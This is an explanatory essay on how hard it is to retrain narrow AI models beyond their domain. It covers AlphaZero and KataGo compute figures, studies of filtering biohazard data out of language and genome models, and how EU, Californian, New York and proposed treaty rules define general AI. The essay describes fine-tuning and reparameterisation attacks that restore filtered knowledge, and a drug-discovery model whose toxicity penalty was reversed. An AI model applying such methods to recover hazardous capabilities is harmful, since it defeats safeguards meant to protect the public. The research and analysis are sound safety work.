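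The danger of publishing a method depends on how much it adds to what people can already do. Levine and colleagues released the weights of talkie, a model trained on old texts, under an open licence, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, hoped that the training data would follow. Luo and colleagues released the weights, data and full training pipeline of TypewriterLM, another such model. Anyone with enough chips could remove the date filters from that pipeline and train a model on modern text, but the risk is small because the network follows the published design of Meta's Llama 3.

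The fixed-model argument's premise about further training is hardest to defend when the weights are published. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can decide whether anyone trains it again, but once the weights are public, the premise has to hold for everyone who has a copy. If a developer publishes only the algorithm, the fixed-model argument does not apply, because there is no fixed model yet.

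The other two arguments lead to mistakes about publication. A developer who accepts the safe-programme argument may release an algorithm because its first product was harmless, and one who accepts the dangerous-product argument may withhold a chess network's weights only because the algorithm that trained it is general.

A few trained models are also learning algorithms. Drexler's distilled learner would be one, and publishing it would give everyone a general method of learning. TabPFN, which learns from whatever table it receives, is an existing example on a much smaller scale.

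## The cost of retraining beyond a narrow domain

The argument that a fixed narrow model is safe assumes that nobody will train it further. How plausible that is depends on the *retraining cost*, meaning the data, compute, expertise and time someone needs to make a model competent outside its present range.

Data, compute, time or expertise can each be the main obstacle to retraining. A game program can generate unlimited data from the rules, while a specialist subject may require documents that only experts can write or recognise. Compute and time are partly interchangeable, since 27 chips running for 19 days do about as much work as one chip running for 513 days. Expertise includes knowing how to choose the settings that a published paper leaves out.

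The cost also depends on the starting point, because fine-tuning is cheaper than training from scratch if the existing model has learned something useful for the new task. AlphaZero's chess network cannot take a Go position as input, so its owner would have to pay for a new network. A language model that was never trained on text about a subject can still process such text with no change to its interface, and it has already learned the language.

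### How AlphaZero's method spread

The original AlphaGo learned partly from hundreds of thousands of games between strong human players. According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), getting that many games was a major obstacle to reproducing the program. AlphaGo Zero removed this obstacle in October 2017 by learning only from self-play, and groups of volunteers soon began pooling their computers to reproduce it.

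DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code or trained networks, and its papers left some settings unspecified. Researchers at Facebook had to choose these settings themselves when they rebuilt AlphaZero for Go. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) lists several of their choices, including how many recent games to keep for training and how strongly the search should favour moves it has rarely tried. The team used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for self-play. The program reached superhuman strength after nine days, and the full run took about 16 days and 20 million games.

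Tian and colleagues trained an earlier prototype in April 2018, four months after DeepMind's preprint on AlphaZero, and it won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. They later released their code, networks and self-play games, so other people could have a superhuman Go program without training one.

Volunteers donated GPU time to train Leela Zero, an open-source program for Go, and its chess counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes. Plaat notes that the software came without trained parameters, which the community had to compute together. Training took years, but no single contributor needed a data centre. The Chinese company Tencent built another version for Go, PhoenixGo, and published a trained network. Another project, PolyGames, applied the method to Hex, Othello and Havannah.

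The largest reported reduction in compute came from KataGo, which Wu trained with fewer than 30 GPUs (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019).

| Program | Chips | Training time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero for Go | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13 to 14 days to its final network | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

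The total for AlphaZero is calculated from the training time in the *Science* paper. Wu gives a lower total of 41 TPU-years, which corresponds to about three days of training. Because these totals differ and TPUs and GPUs are different chips, comparing ELF OpenGo with KataGo is more reliable than comparing either program with AlphaZero.

KataGo beat ELF OpenGo in about 60% of their games, after training that Wu estimates took a fiftieth as much computation. He based this figure on GPU time and on an estimate of how many times each program had run its network during self-play, giving larger networks more weight. ELF OpenGo's count is approximate, and Wu did not have the resources to repeat its training run, so some of the saving may come from more efficient software rather than better learning.

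### Where KataGo's saving came from

One improvement concerns the length of the search. Each game gives only one result from which to learn the value of positions, so it helps to play many games quickly. The move probabilities improve more when the program searches for longer. Wu handled both by running a long search on a quarter of the turns and a short one on the rest, and using only the long searches as training examples. At the start of training, the limits were 600 and 100 simulations, for an average of

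0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225

per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800.

Another improvement gives the network more detailed feedback. A loss doesn't show where on the board the network went wrong, so KataGo also learns to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game. If it misjudges a corner, the prediction error is large in that corner.

Wu measured the effect of each technique by removing it and doing a shorter training run of about two days. The table shows how much more training was needed to reach the same strength without each technique.

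| Technique removed | Specific to Go? | Increase in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | no | 1.37 times |
| Extra exploration, later removed from the training targets | no | 1.25 times |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | no | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | no | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | yes | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and rules for ending games | yes | 1.55 times |

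The four general techniques together cut training computation by a factor of about 3.6, and the two Go-specific ones cut it by a further factor of about 2.6. All six account for a factor of about nine out of the claimed 50. Wu thinks that the techniques help more in longer runs and that engineering differences explain some of the rest.

Even general techniques may save less computation in another game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that Go may benefit from completing more of its long games, while chess may benefit more from fully searching more positions. A developer moving from Go to chess would therefore have to work out again how best to use the computation.

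The compute needed also rises with the level of skill required. KataGo's first run took 513 GPU-days, but its later, stronger networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Wu reports that several people used his code to go from random play to strong amateur level in a few days on a single GPU. Training a Go network can therefore be a hobbyist's project or a large shared effort, depending on the skill required.

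Training on varied data can also remove the need for later retraining. Most versions of AlphaZero for Go learned one board size and one set of rules. Wu varied both during KataGo's self-play, so a single network can play on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19 under several sets of rules.

These projects show that a game network's narrow scope is easy to overcome with the rules of the new game, a published method and some hardware. Compute was the only very expensive part, and its price fell by a large factor in about two years. The results are weaker evidence about subjects where nobody can generate the data by simulation.

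### Removing hazardous biology from a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. All the models had the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens, about 550 billion, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data unusually well.

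The filter had up to two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The second was a small language model trained to detect whether a flagged document was actually about the unwanted subject. The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Even when O'Brien and colleagues used both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training.

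The models then answered multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Guessing would score about 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

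| | No filter | Strong filter | Second stage used late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, options rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models lost most of their measurable knowledge of the subject, but their general scores hardly changed. They scored above chance when they could compare the answer options, which may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

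O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject to test how long the filtering would remain effective. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best methods that suppress knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid one of those methods but did not teach the filtered models the missing subject.

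In absolute terms, this still takes little compute. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and the fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, but they expect good data to be harder to obtain. The test and its accompanying documents had cost their creators more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how the quality of such a collection affects the result.

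A user can avoid retraining by putting the missing information in the input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models lacked the relevant facts but could still understand and use them, so they did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous text, reduced this ability. No combination of defences worked when the testers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

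Open-book questions are a limited test of a model's danger, because a person who has found the right paper could read it without the model. The result matters more for tasks that require combining many papers. Access to information can also be useful if a company keeps the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could then connect the same filtered model to a specialist database for trusted users only.

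Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can behave badly without specialised knowledge. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

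### Later tests of filtering

Sorting the data is difficult because useful and unwanted text occur together. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They did this partly because GPT-2, an early language model, had learned some French from short quotations in English documents.

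One study of training-data filtering used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained on token-filtered text predicted medical writing only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect in larger models. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical examinations, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

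This supports the finding that absent data limit what a model knows, but it doesn't show how quickly the knowledge can return. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured that by fine-tuning models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. It also tested a method that goes beyond filtering by changing the parameters once every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text.

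| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

With document filtering alone, about 100,000 tokens were enough for the largest model. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested when a model could predict medical text as well as before. A model might get there largely by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers, well before it could answer difficult questions about them. Estimates of how much retraining a model needs therefore depend heavily on the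 test of success. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller, and their subject was broader.

With suppression, the largest model needed two million tokens, about 20 times as many as with document filtering but still very little text. Suppression also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, though less than token filtering did at that model size.

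A more direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance* comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They define the time to recover a skill as the smallest number of updates that any allowed attack needs:

τ(θ) = min over attacks a of τ(θ; a)

Here θ is the released model's parameters, and τ(θ; a) is the number of updates attack a takes to bring the error on the target task below a chosen level. The recovery time is set by the fastest attack, so if one attack takes 10,000 updates and another takes 300, it is 300. An experiment with only a few attacks can miss the fastest one and overestimate the recovery time, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on their models probably exist.

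Rosati and colleagues argue that a model can lack information and still recover it quickly. Different sets of parameters can compute the same function. For example, a network can multiply its input by 6 in one step, or by 2 and then by 3. Gradient descent changes these two versions at different speeds, so how fast a model learns a subject depends partly on how it represents what it has already learned.

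They tested this on the models from *Deep Ignorance* by changing the parameters in a way that took little compute and left each model's outputs the same. The change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly. After 293 updates, it scored 42.7% on new questions, below both the 60.0% it reached without the change and the 45.3% of the unchanged filtered model. A change of the same kind made the filtered model learn faster. It nearly matched the unfiltered model on the training questions but scored 54% on new questions, compared with the unfiltered model's 60%.

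The slowed-down model learned slowly even though it had read the removed documents, which is a good reason to distrust speed of learning as a measure of ignorance. Rosati and colleagues also suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance. Their evidence for that is weaker, because it comes from three runs of 293 updates each, far fewer than the 10,000 in the original experiment, and does not show that the filtered models had any hidden knowledge before fine-tuning. For now, it is safer to say that filtering removes knowledge than to predict how long the gap will last.

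### Leaving viruses out of a genome model

Evo 2 learned to predict DNA sequences from 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, according to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026). Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from the training data. They did this for safety, because anyone can download the model and train it further.

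The earlier Evo model had a much larger gap in its training data, which came only from prokaryotes such as bacteria, and it failed to predict how mutations affect human proteins. *Language modelling techniques for analysing the impact of human genetic variation* (2025) suggests that the lack of human data may explain this failure, and says that Evo would need another expensive round of pretraining to become suitable for the human genome. This is a judgement about cost, not the result of trying to fine-tune the model.

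*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had excluded from training, to test how well the exclusion worked. In some cases, the model quickly acquired the missing knowledge. The exclusion may still limit people who use Evo 2 as released, but it gives much less protection against someone willing to retrain it.

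The choice of viruses in a test can affect such results. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), retroviruses make up 926 of the 1,461 test sequences from viruses that infect humans, so a good average could mostly reflect that one family. The study therefore also reports how models recover when the fine-tuning data contain no retroviruses.

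The two Evo models suggest that how hard it is to fill a gap in a model's training depends less on the gap's size than on how far it is from what the model has already learned. Evo 2 had trained on a huge range of other genomes, so fine-tuning could build on much of what it had learned from them. A network trained only on chess would have no comparable basis for learning biology.

### Changing the objective

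Developers who filter training data assume that leaving data out keeps a model from doing harm. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a different case. The researchers used a program that designs possible medicines by proposing molecules and scoring them, normally with a penalty for predicted toxicity. For a security exercise, they reversed the penalty so that the program favoured toxicity. Within hours, it had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic.

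The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so the exercise did not show that the predictions were right or that anyone could produce the substances. It did show that the data had not been the main limit. A program has to identify toxic molecules to avoid them, and the same ability can be used to find them. Removing all data about toxicity would have made the program worse at designing safe medicines.

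AlphaZero is a harmless parallel. Reversing the sign of its value estimate in the search would make the program prefer losing positions, without any new games or training. A model may therefore need almost no retraining when the unwanted task is the opposite of the intended one.

### Stronger learners

Persuasion may get past a model's learned refusal, but it would not supply facts the model had never learned. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not acquire the missing knowledge from training on unrelated text. This limit lasts until someone adds the relevant data, and how hard it is to overcome depends on what data they can get and how much the model already knows about related subjects.

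The largest language model in these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it before it was competitive with other models of its size. Larger models may relearn a filtered subject more easily. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000, as the models became nine times larger. The larger model was originally trained on nine times as much text, so the fine-tuning it needed was only about a twelfth as large relative to its original training. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has a greater effect in larger models, but their finding concerns what the models know before fine-tuning and does not imply that the filtering is harder to undo.

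A strong enough learner might not need fine-tuning. It could combine information from a few hundred papers in its input, or infer some of what its developers had removed. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* did not test this, because it used single abstracts and questions that a non-expert could easily answer from them. Most of the other results come from multiple-choice questions or from how well a model predicts text, which don't show whether a retrained model could help someone complete a difficult project.

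The price of expertise may fall too, because AI agents can already train other models. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting good data to be the main obstacle, but their experiments used documents that other researchers had already gathered. A better test would give a capable agent a fixed budget and a model whose training data had been filtered to exclude a harmless subject, then have the agent find the data needed to teach the model that subject.

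## What laws and policy proposals count as narrow

Laws that place extra duties on general AI systems must distinguish them from narrow ones. In the notation m = A(D, b), lawmakers could look at the trained model m, its data D, the computing power included in the budget b, or the algorithm A. The laws of the European Union, California and New York apply to models and identify them partly by computing power. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would also restrict research on algorithms.

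### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places documentation and copyright duties on companies that supply a *general-purpose AI model* in the EU. Under Article 3(63), such a model "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. It resembles the range of a model, R(m), but does not include a list of tasks or a threshold for competence.

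The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a test that is easier to apply. The Commission thought it impossible to list all the relevant tasks, so it chose two indicators. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because image and video generators can produce a wide range of content.

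The threshold is roughly the amount of compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. For many language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This formula gives about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP for the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, so they fall below the threshold even though they learned from general text.

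The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and allows exceptions in both directions. Several of its examples are models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, that still do not count:

- A model that plays only chess or video games fails the test because it cannot generate language, images or video.
- A model that only transcribes speech passes the test because it generates text, but the Commission excludes it because it performs a narrow set of tasks.

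MAV, the transformer trained on four board games, writes its moves as text. With enough training compute, a model like MAV could pass the test and would then need the same exception as the transcription model.

The Commission's 2025 consultation draft relied more on training data than the final version, whose exceptions depend on what the model can do. According to a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP and let developers rebut the presumption by pointing to a model's modality or training data. The Commission raised the threshold in the final version because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic and nonprofit groups that trained them only for research.

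Training a model further can change its status. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets a rough threshold of more than a third of the original training compute, which the Commission expects to exclude most fine-tuning. But compute is a poor guide to how much a model's range has changed, since Glarou and Jaggi needed very little fine-tuning to undo the effect of filtering medical text.

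If the original provider trains a general-purpose model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model. A "model" in this sense can therefore gain new abilities, unlike a trained model with fixed parameters.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. According to the guidelines, the Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

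### Foundation models in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, starts from the *foundation model*. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, such a model meets three conditions:

1. its developer trained it on a broad data set;
2. its developer designed it for generality of output;
3. people can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

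SB 53's conditions concern the data, the developer's aim and what the model could be adapted to do. None of them directly concerns how well the model performs now, which is the main question under the EU definition. The adaptability condition is close to asking how much retraining a model needs for new tasks, but SB 53 sets no limit on the amount. AlphaZero's chess network could learn Go if someone replaced its input and output layers and trained it again, so the condition has little meaning unless it refers to adaptation that takes much less work than training a new model.

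Most of the law's duties apply only to *frontier models*, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary of any risk assessment for models they use internally. Lawmakers acknowledged that foundation models behind the frontier might also pose catastrophic risks in future. The state's Department of Technology must review the frontier definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

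New York's definitions are now nearly the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, while the final version follows California's law on which models are covered. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *The RAISE Act*, list the same three conditions for a foundation model and the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

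### Aguirre's definition

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defines narrow AI as a system that is trained for one task or a small set of tasks and "requires retraining for new tasks". A general-purpose system, by contrast, can perform many tasks it was not explicitly trained for and can learn new ones while in use. Aguirre also describes narrow AI as having a predictable scope, like ordinary software. For example, a strong chess program will only play chess, even though nobody can predict its every move.

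These criteria can conflict. TabPFN counts as general because it learns from a new table without retraining, but also as narrow because it handles only tables. The definition also doesn't depend on how much time or computing power retraining takes, so a system that a hobbyist can retrain in an afternoon is as narrow as one that needs a data centre.

A table of AI types in Aguirre's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* mixes up algorithms and models by listing chess-playing programs as narrow and MuZero as general-purpose. MuZero's networks, each trained on a single game, are narrow by his definition, and only its learning algorithm fits the general-purpose label.

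Aguirre's proposal focuses on AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, which he considers the most dangerous kind. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. More limited and controllable systems could qualify for protection from this liability, and specialised systems would face oversight in proportion to their risk. He would also put hard caps on the computation for training and running AI. A superhuman chess network has very little generality, so it would probably face few duties.

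### A draft treaty that restricts research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work on technical governance at MIRI and want to stop the development of AI that substantially exceeds people at all cognitive tasks until it can be made safe, which might take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit each training run by its compute:

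| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| up to 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | approval and monitoring |
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited |

These limits would prevent anyone from training a language model similar to DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside monitored facilities, the coalition would also ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025.

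Scher and colleagues also propose limits on research because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. They cite an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval. Progress can also come suddenly. In the same research, the transformer alone accounts for a 7.2-fold reduction, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Entirely new methods might need far less compute than today's.

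The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Monitored training runs could use only approved methods, for example from a published list, and inspectors would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors would also interview researchers and rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

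The draft treaty makes explicit exceptions for narrow systems. It would protect "safe, application-specific AI activities" such as self-driving cars, and Scher and colleagues want its research limits to allow new narrow models. Its compute thresholds, however, do not depend on generality. The Commission's example of a chess model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is exactly at the upper limit. A slightly larger one would need an exception under the treaty but would still fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

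### Three AlphaZero cases

The table applies each text to AlphaZero's chess network, to its learning algorithm, and to a bundle of many game networks with a program that picks the right one.

| | Chess network | Learning algorithm | Bundle of game networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | outside the rules | outside the rules | almost certainly outside |
| **California and New York** | outside the rules | outside the rules | outside the rules |
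| **Aguirre** | narrow | general, judging by his MuZero example | narrow, since a new game needs retraining |
| **Scher and colleagues** | allowed, with approval above 10²² FLOP | uncertain if new | allowed if each training run is |

The enacted laws apply to models that someone has trained or begun to train, so they do not cover the algorithm. When developers estimate a model's cumulative training compute, the Commission also lets them leave out compute used for exploratory research that only helps people learn better training techniques. The compute DeepMind used to invent AlphaZero's method would therefore not count towards the total for a model later trained with that method.

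It is less clear how to count AlphaZero's self-play, which used far more chips than training the network. For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission counts compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, which seems to exclude self-play. The Act also has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. For that threshold, the Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, which would probably include self-play. The difference does not affect the chess network, which produces only moves, but it could matter for a language model that learns from its own output.

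A bundle of a thousand game networks would fail the EU's modality test for the same reason. It could still qualify by exception if a thousand games counted as a wide range of distinct tasks, but the Commission describes "playing chess or video games" as a narrow set. Under SB 53, the bundle's combined training data might be broad, but the bundle would not be designed for general output, and it would be no easier to adapt than its separate networks.

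The treaty would have little effect on most game networks. KataGo's first full run took 513 GPU-days on V100 chips, which perform up to about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips ran at half their top speed, the run used about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the level that needs approval. The run's roughly 27 chips together were also much less powerful than 16 H100s.

AlphaZero's algorithm would be a hard case if someone first proposed it under the treaty. All the networks it trained were narrow, which is a reason to allow it. But the algorithm was a new and general way of learning, and later researchers adapted it to other problems. KataGo raises a similar problem, because four of Wu's techniques for saving compute were not specific to Go. An exception for narrow applications could therefore allow research that also improves general systems.

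### Regulating models, compute or methods

One reason to regulate models is that a learning algorithm does no harm until someone trains a model with it. Regulators can also test a finished model directly. A rule based on the range of tasks a model can do would exempt a chess network however much compute it used, and would cover a small but surprisingly capable model.

Nobody can test a model before it exists, but developers can estimate its training compute in advance, and the EU can require them to notify the Commission before training is complete. California's annual review must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter, but the abilities of the finished model are better evidence of whether it is general.

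A narrow model can also be dangerous within its domain. Evo 2 produces DNA sequences, so it doesn't meet the EU's modality test for general-purpose models, however much compute was used to train it. Rules for general-purpose models are unsuited to this kind of risk, which calls for separate rules on biological models.

A narrow product is also weak evidence of what its developer will train next. Compute limits help because they apply to every training run, whatever the developer has made before. Another option is to regulate the developer. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, and the largest companies must also report on risks from models that they use only internally. The law doesn't restrict developers' methods, and it covers a laboratory that moves from narrow to general models only once the laboratory plans to use more than 10²⁶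 operations.

Fixed compute thresholds become less reliable as algorithms improve. This matters less for the laws in California and New York, because they mainly require companies to publish information and their thresholds can be changed. It is a serious problem for a treaty meant to keep everyone below a certain level of capability for decades. Scher and colleagues are right that limits on training compute alone will not achieve that.

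Restricting research would have serious drawbacks. Officials would have to monitor scientists and judge what a method could lead to before anyone had tried it, and they would probably block some harmless work. Scher and colleagues accept that such restrictions are normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power even more, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the restrictions. People who think the risk is much smaller, or who expect researchers to learn how to control advanced AI in time, have little reason to accept limits on research.
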